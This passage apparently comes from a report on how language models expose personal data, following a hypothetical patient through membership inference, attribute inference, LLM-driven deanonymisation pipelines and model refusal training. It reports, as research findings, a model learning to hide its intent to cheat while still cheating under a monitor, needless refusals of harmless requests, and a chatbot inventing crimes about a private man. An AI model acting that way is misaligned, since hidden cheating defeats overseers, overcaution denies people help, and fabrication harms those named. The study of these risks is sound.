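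She could avoid the problem by writing 1,000 similar nonsense sentences in advance, publishing one chosen at random and keeping the rest private. If a later model was not trained on the published sentence, there is a one in a thousand chance that it gives that sentence the highest probability of all 1,000. Researchers have tried similar "copyright traps". But a sentence that appears only once will usually affect the model too little for her to detect, so she would have to repeat it in many posts, and a developer who removes duplicates might delete the copies.

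Maria could also use the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose. If a passage passes, that is evidence that it was in the training data. But a developer cannot cite a failed extraction as evidence that it never used a text.

The weakness of these tests therefore makes it harder for Maria's former partner to learn that her record was in the training data, and also for Maria to show that the research group used it. Differential privacy quantifies this trade-off. At ε = 1, nobody can obtain strong evidence from the model that a single record was in its training data, whatever their purpose. Many commercial services also withhold the probabilities that the better tests need, which hinders both Maria and her former partner.

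Unlike her former partner, Maria can use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask a controller whether it is processing her personal data, although national law may restrict that right for research. If the group has kept its dataset and answers honestly, it can search for her name and tell her with near certainty. A regulator can demand the same records. The developer can therefore be held accountable through its records while the model itself reveals as little as possible.

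The model's answers about its training can't replace those documents. Shi and colleagues tested two indirect ways of questioning a model. One names a text's source and asks the model to complete the text, and the other asks it to pick the original from several altered versions. Both had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. Asking directly is unlikely to work better, since a chatbot has no list of its training documents. It may answer yes because the question suggested it, or no because its developer trained it to give a standard reply. A refusal doesn't prove anything by itself either, but a model that refused to discuss people only when they were in its dataset would reveal who they were.

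## Inferring facts about a person

Leaving Maria's note out of the training data would prevent extraction and membership inference, but a model could still infer her illness from her gardening posts.

### How weak clues add up

Take the three clues in Maria's posts: blurred sight in hot weather, a numb left hand and an infusion every six months. Suppose that one in 500 members of the forum has multiple sclerosis. Suppose also that members with the disease are 30 times as likely as other members to mention the first clue, 5 times as likely to mention the second and 50 times as likely to mention the third. (These figures are only for illustration.) As with a membership test, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

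posterior odds = 1/499 × 30 × 5 × 50 ≈ 15.

Together, the clues raise the probability that Maria has the disease to about 94%, although no single clue would have raised it above 10%. The calculation treats the clues as independent, so the result is too high if they tend to occur together for other reasons.

A language model relies on what it learned in training about which symptoms and treatments go together, instead of doing this sum. When someone gives it Maria's posts and asks about her health, it assigns a high probability to the words "multiple sclerosis". Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can list the clues and compare several explanations.

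A model can infer other facts in the same way. Complaints about rent and part-time work suggest a low income, and a mention of a school-leaving exam suggests the writer's age. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions must turn right from the left-hand lane.

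### How accurate the guesses are

Staab and colleagues were the first to measure this ability across many attributes. They took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled each writer's age, sex, location, income, education, occupation, relationship status and place of birth where the comments gave enough evidence. The labelling took about 112 hours in total. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for the same facts.

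GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time after commercial software removed place names and other identifiers from the comments, because local slang and habits remained.

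These figures show that GPT-4 was about as good as a careful investigator at inferring facts from a profile. The 62.5% figure for income does not apply to Reddit users in general, because the researchers chose forums where people tend to discuss themselves and scored only facts that a human reader could find. The labels are also the researchers' own conclusions, which the users never confirmed. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found no memorisation beyond a few common quotations and web addresses.

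Larger models did better in this study. Similarly, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on more text generally inferred attributes more accurately, perhaps because they had learned more associations between clues and facts. The models also differed in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra text.

More recent studies have looked at which posts expose a person. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that records the posts behind each guess. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it correctly inferred 86.7% of invented users' attributes, compared with 88.7% for Staab and colleagues' method with the same model. From 93,591 real comments by 208 Reddit users, it correctly inferred age for 80.8% of the users and sex for 88.5%.

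A typical guess about a real user relied on about 3% of that person's posts. When the researchers gave a model only those posts, it still got 51.9% of the attributes right, compared with 7.5% when it got the same number of randomly chosen posts. Maria could therefore protect herself quite well by deleting a few posts if she knew which ones, but she probably wouldn't. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

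None of these tests covered health. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested whether a model could infer health information from 240 simulated conversations. They drew profiles from an American national health survey and had one model play each person while another played a supportive chatbot. They told the model playing the person to keep personal information private by default. A separate model then tried to recover 21 attributes from the conversation, including the severity of any depression and the use of medication.

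The model could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile from a single conversation, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. This is less surprising because people who seek support for their mental health reveal something about it by asking. A model playing a person from a written profile may also leave clearer clues than a real person would, although the researchers found a similar amount of disclosure overall in real counselling transcripts.

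Photographs also contain clues to where they were taken, such as road markings, plants and roof styles. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested how closely two commercial models could locate ordinary images. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within those distances. A blind guess would almost never come within a kilometre. The errors varied greatly, so a model might find Maria's street from one photograph of her garden and place another in the wrong country.

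### From a pseudonym to a name

A stranger who infers the diagnosis from the forum can harm Maria only if he also finds out who is behind the pseudonym.

In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public accounts on a film website. Their method needed data in neat tables and an expert to adapt it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built an attack that works on ordinary posts (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). It starts from a person's LinkedIn profile, which gives their real name and career, and looks for the same person among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum.

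A language model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The attack converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people get similar numbers, and keeps the 100 closest candidates. Another model picks the most likely candidate or none. A stronger model then compares the pair in detail and gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores any match below a chosen score.

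When the cutoff for that score was set so that 99% of the attack's matches were right, the attack found 45.1% of 987 people. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%, and numerical similarity alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the models' detailed comparison of candidates.

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They gave an AI agent with web search a description of a Hacker News user, without names or links, and asked it to identify the user. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

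All these users had publicly linked their forum accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed the links for the test. People who link their accounts this way probably take less care to hide than Maria does, so the attack would find a smaller share of people like her. Success also depends on how much someone writes. Another test matched Reddit users across film forums by the films they discussed. At a setting where 90% of matches were right, the attack found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

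A model may identify someone even when nobody asks it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised file and a second source that overlapped with it, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 linked the file to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers also repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 users and only two slightly altered ratings for each target. GPT-5 found 79.2% of the targets, the original method found 56.0% to 60.2%, and Claude 4.5 found 53.3%.

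Web search explains only part of this success. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and had their own web pages. The five best of the 15 set-ups they tested named 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. With search turned off, three models whose weights anyone can download still named 15% to 28%, so they must have learned something about these people in training.

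In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* that they had given models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. If Maria writes under her own name elsewhere and the model has learned her style, an unsigned post might be enough to identify her.

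The falling cost of identification has legal consequences because cost is one factor in deciding whether someone is identifiable under the GDPR. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for consultation on 7 July, the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money needed to identify people. If identifying someone costs only a few dollars, a hospital or forum can no longer assume that nobody would bother. Data that was anonymous when released may have become personal data since.

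### The No Inference criterion

A general fact can let someone draw a conclusion about a particular person. For example, if green is a popular colour, Connor probably likes green. It would be absurd to treat the fact that green is popular as Connor's personal data for that reason. The Board uses this example to explain when an inference counts against a dataset's anonymity.

A dataset fails the No Inference criterion if someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data being tested, and be impossible to draw from general knowledge or data about the population. The criterion covers AI models as well as tables and statistics. Failing it does not automatically make a dataset personal data, but whoever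 holds the dataset must examine it more closely.

The hardest part to establish is whether an inference relies on the data. According to paragraph 71 of the draft, the tester would ideally trace how someone reached the conclusion. If that is impossible, for instance because the process is opaque, the tester can compare versions of the data made with and without the person's records. If the original data is gone, the tester can instead show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

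Footnote 43 states the comparison more formally. Let D be the original dataset and D′ the same dataset without John Smith's records. Let A be the process that turns the original data into the data under test, giving two versions, A(D) and A(D′). Someone uses each version, along with whatever else they know, to predict a fact S about Smith. If the prediction works the same way with both versions, it cannot have come from Smith's records. For a language model, A is the training procedure, and A(D) and A(D′) are two trained models. This is the counterfactual test, and differential privacy guarantees in advance that the two models will behave almost alike.

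In one of the Board's examples, a bank holds anonymised records of past loans, which show that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank concludes that a new applicant with those attributes is a bad risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant. But the records may still be anonymous, because he was never in them and so they cannot have revealed anything taken from his data.

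In another example, a supposedly anonymous dataset is made from information about the members of a rowing club. Someone analyses it and works out that it includes Alex's data, which means that Alex belongs to the club. A version made without his data could not have revealed this, so the dataset has leaked a fact about him.

*Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, welcomes this distinction because almost every useful analysis allows some conclusion about somebody. If any such conclusion made the source data personal, hardly any research data could be anonymous. The commentary also calls the guidelines "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". For example, a hospital can easily compare two versions of a table by recalculating it without one patient, but the developer of a large language model would have to compare groups of people instead, as the better studies of memorisation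 do.

### Which disclosures depend on Maria's data

The test gives different answers for the different ways in which a model could expose Maria.

| What someone learns from the model | If her notes and posts had been left out of training |
|---|---|
| The rest of her clinical note, from its opening words | The model could not reproduce the note |
| That her record was in the dataset | There would be no record to detect |
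| Her diagnosis, from forum posts pasted into the chat | The model would give the same answer |
| Her street, from a photograph of her garden | The model would almost certainly do as well |
| Her pseudonym, from an unsigned piece about gardening | The model would probably fail |

The diagnosis is like the bank loan. The posts someone pastes into the chat are extra information, which he could give to either version of the model. The model supplies only the medical knowledge, which one patient among thousands does not noticeably change.

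Recognising Maria's writing, by contrast, requires the model to have come across her before. Desai and colleagues asked models how familiar they were with particular authors. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but of none of 91 stories by unknown writers. This is only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model without particular authors. Still, a model can hardly name a pseudonym that appears nowhere in its training data or in the chat. Leaving prolific online writers' posts out of training would therefore protect them from this kind of identification, but deleting the posts afterwards would not change existing models.

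Most inferences about Maria's health, age or income would still succeed if nobody had trained on her data. If a court found that the research group had used her notes unlawfully and ordered it to remove every trace of them from the model, someone could paste her posts into the model the next day and get the same diagnosis. A duty based on the group's misuse of her training data does not cover this inference, because the misuse did not cause it.

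Other legal duties may cover this kind of inference. Anyone who pastes her posts into a chatbot is using her personal data, and the answer is new personal data about her health. An employer who did this would need a legal basis and an exception for health data, and would struggle to find either. Her former partner may have no such duties, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. It can still apply to a company that provides the means for those activities, which might include the company running the chatbot.

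### The argument that the harm is the same

This distinction might not matter to Maria. Her employer could pass her over for promotion whether the model had memorised her note or guessed her illness from her posts, and either way she would lose control over who knows she is ill.

KC and colleagues give an example in which nobody repeats a record. A cancer survivor lives in a country whose law lets her keep a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and the chatbot's operator stores this because she has switched on the memory feature. Later she asks the chatbot to help with an insurance form. Its draft answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. In KC and colleagues' account, each step is lawful on its own, but together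 the steps deprive her of the protection the law was meant to give.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions others draw from it. They proposed a right that would protect people from harmful inferences wherever the underlying knowledge came from. It covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions.

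Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An employer who used Maria's gardening posts to judge her health would fail the first requirement even if the conclusion was correct. The right does not depend on whose data trained the model, so it would protect her even if the research group had never seen her notes.

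Rainer Mühlhoff set out the idea of predictive privacy in a 2021 paper of that name. On his account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. Individual consent cannot prevent this, because if enough patients agree to share their data, a company can train a model on it and make predictions about a patient who never agreed.

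Mühlhoff's argument exposes a weakness in the counterfactual test. The test removes one person's data at a time, and each time what the model has learned stays the same. Repeating this for everyone in the dataset would suggest that nobody's data mattered, although without any of it there might be no model. The value and danger of the training data lie in the collection as a whole. Maria's illness is a poor example of this, because textbooks describe multiple sclerosis well enough for a model to recognise it. But if a company discovered from patients' records that some shopping pattern predicts the disease, its ability to make that prediction would come from the patients' records collectively.

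Critics of such proposals can reply that people routinely draw conclusions about each other. A friend who read Maria's posts might also suspect multiple sclerosis and urge her to see a doctor. If Maria had pasted them into a chatbot herself before her diagnosis, the same answer would have helped her. A rule against the inference would remove this benefit along with the harm, and a model often cannot identify who is asking.

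The word "reasonable" is also very open to interpretation. Insurers have long used statistics about groups to predict what will happen to individuals, and people disagree about which of these predictions are fair. Companies would resist explaining their methods, which they regard as trade secrets. Predictive privacy could also burden medical research, which often aims to predict disease in people who took no part in the study. However, Mühlhoff's condition about harmful decisions leaves room for research that only produces knowledge.

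The EU's Court of Justice has closed part of the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt described. In 2022 it held that data counts as sensitive if someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, in that case from a partner's name. In 2023 it held that a company that calculates credit scores is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A bank or employer that infers a diagnosis already faces strict rules.

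The reply therefore justifies rules on inference, but it does not show that those rules follow from the missing consent. If an employer infers Maria's illness, she has the same claim against the employer as someone whose data no developer ever used. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would also do little about her former partner, because he is not an organisation making an official decision. Mühlhoff's definition could cover him if he used the diagnosis against her, for example in a custody dispute, but it would be hard to enforce against a private person at home.

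### Wrong guesses and invented facts

In the worked example, about 6% of the people with Maria's three clues do not have multiple sclerosis. Some might have rheumatoid arthritis, which doctors also treat with infusions that can be about six months apart. An employer who believed the model would treat people in this 6% as if they had multiple sclerosis, and they would find it hard to correct a belief they didn't know about.

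Attempts to identify people can also harm those who are misidentified. Even if 99% of an attack's matches are right, ten in every thousand name the wrong person. Wen and Li looked at cases in which a search had found the right person but the model chose another answer. In 81.6% of them, the model named a specific person unconnected to the interview. That person could then be blamed for someone else's opinions or wrongly thought to have someone else's illness.

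Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A prediction can satisfy this rule if the controller presents it as a prediction, since "probably has multiple sclerosis" may be a fair summary of the evidence even when the person is healthy. Britain's ICO advises organisations to record such results as statistically informed guesses rather than facts. When a chatbot words a prediction as "She has multiple sclerosis", the user cannot tell from the answer that it is a guess.

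Sometimes a model makes claims about a person without any evidence. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT had invented the crimes and the sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025.

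A model can produce such a story because it is trained to predict a likely next word, even when it has no information about the subject. When asked about an unfamiliar name from a small town, it may produce the kind of text in which such names appear, such as newspaper crime reports, which often name private citizens. The true details made the story more believable to anyone who knew Holmen. They may have come from the training data or from lucky guesses, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

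Noyb argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy principle. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that web search had since improved its accuracy. When noyb filed the complaint, the updated ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. But web search adds information to a particular answer without changing the model's weights, so noyb was concerned that the false story might still be in the model.

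In an earlier case, noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person, which would have largely removed them from ChatGPT's answers.

The accuracy principle applies whether or not the person consented to training. Holmen would have had the same complaint if he had allowed OpenAI to use everything he had ever written. The principle also makes it harder to limit what models learn about private people. A developer could make a model more accurate about Holmen by training it on more information about him, but that would increase the risk that it memorised the information. For someone who is not a public figure, it would usually be better for the model to answer "I don't know".

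## Training models to decline, and how reliably they do

When a chatbot answers "I don't know" to a question about a private person, or declines to discuss that person's health, it is usually because its developer trained it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should treat such questions.

### What the developers ask for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, requires them to withhold people's private or sensitive details, even those that anyone could find on the web (OpenAI, 2025). This is a root rule, so neither users nor the companies that build products on the models can override it. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model should give out the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office, but not the mayor's personal mobile number. A model can also break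 the Spec by being too cautious, for example by declining to list local estate agents, who want the public to contact them.

The model may translate, summarise or reorganise text that the user supplies, even if it would otherwise withhold it, because the user already has the information. For example, it may turn an uploaded directory of former students into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. But it may not fill in missing parts of material it would otherwise withhold, so if a user pastes in only the opening words of Maria's note, the model should not supply the rest.

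The privacy rule does not mention guesses. If Maria's former partner pastes in her gardening posts, he has supplied the text, but the diagnosis isn't in it. Under the Spec's section on medical questions, the model should list possible causes and suggest seeing a doctor instead of stating a diagnosis. That answer would still point him towards multiple sclerosis. OpenAI's usage policies, which bind users, were stricter in October 2025. They prohibited classifying people by their traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. But a model rarely has evidence of what a user will do with an answer, and under the Spec it should not ask about intent to decide whether to refuse.

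OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The new version, dated 29 October 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar overall to the previous version, although the explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section covers what a model remembers about its users. The model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not mention a fact merely because it is available. In one example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

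Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among those Claude may need to weigh against others. Claude is meant to handle ordinary privacy questions through this weighing, because the constitution's few absolute prohibitions concern other matters, such as biological weapons. Claude can therefore help a journalist investigate whether a minister hid a serious illness, but it is also harder for an outsider to establish that a particular answer broke a rule.

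These documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec itself that the models it sells do not yet fully follow it.

### How training teaches a model to decline

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, including the opening of Maria's note. Developers change this behaviour in a later stage called post-training. In *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI (2025) says this stage has two aims. The model should refuse requests for private information and be less likely to repeat its training data. OpenAI gives addresses and contact details as examples of what its models learn to withhold.

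The simplest method is to train the model on requests paired with example replies, such as a question about a private person's illness paired with a polite refusal. This training uses the same next-word procedure as before and makes the model more likely to decline similar requests. The examples must also include requests that look similar but deserve an answer, such as a question about an illness that a politician has announced. Otherwise the model may learn to decline whenever a name appears near a medical term.

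Most developers then use people's preferences. Reviewers read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model to give each answer a score, r, so that the probability of a reviewer preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, reviewers should prefer A about 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many answers, and the procedure adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on what the reviewers cared about. If they marked down every leak but hardly noticed needless refusals, the chatbot would learn to refuse too often.

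A model can do part of the reviewers' work by applying written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise its draft answers against a principle and rewrite them, then trained it on the rewritten answers. The model also chose which of two answers fitted a principle better. Anthropic still uses this method alongside prepared examples and human ratings.

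Some models also learn to reason about the rules before they answer. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model a request with the relevant rules and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. They then trained the model on the best results with the rules removed, so that it had to recall the rules itself. After that, they used reinforcement learning, with a second model that had the rules scoring the answers.

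### Rewarding the right disclosure

Many privacy decisions depend on context, so a list of forbidden facts can't settle them. Maria's neurologist may properly share her diagnosis with a nurse, but not with Maria's employer. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow requires considering the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared.

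Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this judgement in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. They generated about 700 invented tasks, each with some facts that the model needed to share and others that it should keep back. The model reasoned about the setting and then wrote its answer, and the reward was

share of the allowed facts it included − share of the forbidden facts it included.

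Suppose Maria asks an assistant to email a colleague to move a meeting that clashes with her infusion. The email may include her name, the old and new dates, and who will lead the meeting. It should not mention the infusion or her diagnosis.

| The assistant's email | Allowed facts | Forbidden facts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains all four allowed facts and nothing else | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
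| Contains everything | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Does not exist, because the assistant declined | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Leaves out one allowed fact and mentions the infusion | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 |

Declining earns no more than revealing everything, so the model has a reason to learn what to leave out. But the last email scores higher than a refusal even though it tells a colleague about Maria's treatment. A developer who thought this was wrong could count forbidden facts double. The last email would then score −0.25, and declining would more often be the best choice for a model that was unsure what to leave out. In choosing the weight, the developer judges how many unhelpful answers are as bad as one leak.

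Training on 700 artificial tasks reduced leaks by up to 40% on PrivacyLens, a separate test with human-checked cases, without noticeably hurting the models' performance. This is encouraging because it suggests the improvement extends beyond the training tasks.

### Leaks and unnecessary refusals

PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also shows that a model's answers about privacy don't reliably predict what it will do. In the study, models acted as assistants with access to a user's messages and files. They often answered correctly when asked whether sharing some fact would be acceptable, then shared it anyway when carrying out a task. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 70B in 39%.

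Developers have since replaced those models, but leaks remained common in 2025. *MAGPIE* (Juneja et al., 2025) gave AI agents 200 tasks that required them to negotiate with one another and in which private facts were relevant to the outcome. GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, despite instructions not to. Even with these leaks, the agents often failed to reach agreement or finish the task.

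The most informative test for everyday use is *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues. They invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each, stored the attributes as a chatbot's memories, and set tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate to share. The worst models disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have withheld. Models that leaked fewer attributes often did so by leaving out information the task needed. When the researchers added instructions to respect privacy, models tended to share everything or nothing.

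GPT-5 did much better on a single task, improperly revealing 0.1% of attributes. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6% of attributes at least once, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. If every task had carried the same independent risk as the first, the 9.6% figure would have been about 4%, so some tasks must have been much riskier than others. The model also leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt, so a user who found nothing wrong with one answer would have learned little about the next.

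Needless refusals are easier to overlook, because people rarely complain about information they never received. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for these refusals with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, including questions about the private details of fictional characters. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the requests outright and another 22% in part. GPT-4 answered nearly all of them, and most of those it refused were about fictional characters. It had apparently learned to react to the form of the question, even when no real person could be harmed.

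Because most questions about people are legitimate, even a low rate of needless refusal blocks many of them. If one in 1,000 such questions seeks something a model should withhold, and the model declines 98% of those and 5% of the rest, it declines about 51 legitimate questions for each improper one. A hospital might accept this from a public information service, but doctors who need summaries of their own patients' notes would soon stop using a model that refused this often.

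These tests mostly give the model the private fact in a message, file or stored memory. They measure whether it can judge what to pass on, but are weaker evidence of whether it would withhold a note it had memorised in training. To test that, researchers need to know whose records were in the training data, which few developers publish. Barmina and colleagues had the data they needed, but only for models without this kind of post-training.

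### Declining to guess

Models have refused to infer personal facts much less often than they have refused to give out phone numbers. In Staab and colleagues' 2023 tests on Reddit profiles, Google's PaLM 2 had the highest refusal rate, at about 11%. Many of those refusals seem to have had causes other than privacy, such as a mention of domestic violence in the comments. Newer models do not reliably refuse more often. Claude Fable 5.2 named so many of the anonymous reviewers in Desai and colleagues' test that it cannot have declined most of the time.

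Developers can train a model not to guess if they define the forbidden guesses narrowly enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained the model to decline questions that a speaker's voice alone can't answer, such as whether the speaker is intelligent or religious. The model can plausibly judge an accent, so OpenAI trained it to answer questions about accents with a caution. After training, the share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. In a related test, the trained model declined 98% of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it should have declined, but answered only 83% of those it should have answered, such as requests involving recordings of famous quotations.

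Written text has no such clear boundary. A request to explain three symptoms reads the same whether the symptoms belong to the person typing, her child or a stranger on a forum. The model could decline when a user asks about someone else's health, but carers, parents and doctors ask such questions constantly. A narrower rule might have it decline only when the user is trying to learn something that an identifiable person has chosen not to disclose. That rule targets the harm more closely, but the model has to infer whether it applies from a few lines of conversation.

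Web search raises the same difficulty with ordinary facts. Mireshghallah and Li report that ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a hidden comment in a web page's code. Pets' names are hardly sensitive, but people use them to answer security questions. Training a model to withhold diagnoses and home addresses would not give it a reason to withhold a pet's name.

### Private facts in written reasoning

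A private fact can appear in a model's intermediate reasoning even if the final answer leaves it out. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Leaky Thoughts*, using models that acted as personal assistants with access to a user's details. When the models reasoned for longer, their answers were more careful, but their reasoning contained more private data. Sometimes they accidentally copied part of that data into the answer.

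How much this matters depends on who can read the reasoning. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning, though it may show a summary. A company that runs an open model can read all of it and may keep it in log files that its staff can search. If a hospital's assistant wrote in its reasoning "the patient has multiple sclerosis, so I should not mention it to her employer", the employer would learn nothing from the reply, but anyone with access to the log could read the diagnosis.

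Developers could also penalise private facts in the reasoning, but a model might then learn to use a fact without writing it down, which would make leaks harder to trace. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. A model may also need to state a fact to judge whether the recipient should have it. Restricting access to the reasoning and deleting it promptly seems safer.

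### Rules about consent

A model's weights do not record where a fact came from, so none of these methods can teach it to treat Maria's note differently because she never consented. The model can learn only rules about content and context.

A rule based on content therefore covers the wrong cases if its purpose is to make up for missing consent. Suppose another patient in the dataset signed a consent form and speaks publicly about living with multiple sclerosis. A model that declines to discuss the health of private individuals might refuse to repeat what she has told newspapers. Suppose also that Maria's record mentions a particular garden centre where she once worked. She consented to the use of neither this detail nor her diagnosis, but the model might disclose the detail because a former job doesn't look sensitive.

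Asking the model to work out whether consent existed would not help, because it could only estimate this from the kind of fact involved and would be wrong in the same cases. A developer could label every document before training, but in experiments so far, models trained with such labels have learned to name a source, which is simpler than applying the conditions attached to it.

By contrast, information that reaches the model during a conversation can come with a label saying how it may be used. A hospital system could send a record marked "for treatment only", and that label would be available to the model when it generates a response. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of their messages are confidential, and tells its models to treat unmarked material as confidential if in doubt. A controller that wants a model to respect the terms on which the controller obtained a record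 therefore has a reason to keep the record in a database and out of the training data.

### When a refusal gives someone away

The research group might try to protect its patients by training the model to decline questions about them, and it could easily write the examples because it has their names. But someone could then use either a refusal or an answer to judge whether a person was in the dataset. Suppose the model declines 90% of questions about patients in the dataset and 10% of questions about other people. A refusal then multiplies the odds that someone was in the dataset by nine. If Maria's former partner began with a 50% suspicion that she was in it, he would be 90% sure after a single refusal. If the model instead answered that it had no information about her, his suspicion would fall to 10%.

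The examples would also put the patients' names back into the training data, next to questions about multiple sclerosis. A model that had not already memorised the connection might learn it from these examples.

ChatGPT users noticed a similar effect in late 2024, when the chatbot broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. Some belonged to people who had complained about what it wrote about them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been in prison. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake. The block worked outside the model's training and did not show that anyone was in the training data. However, it drew unwanted attention to people who had complained and affected everyone who shared a blocked name.

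The remedy is for the model to decline based on the type of request, whoever it concerns. It should give the same reply to a question about Maria's health as to one about a patient it has never encountered or a person who does not exist. The reply also shouldn't suggest that the model has the information, as "I can't share her medical details" does. "I don't discuss the health of private individuals" avoids this problem. To check that the model treats everyone the same way, the research group can ask the same questions about patients in the dataset, similar patients outside it and invented people, and compare how often it declines for each group.

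### What later training can undo

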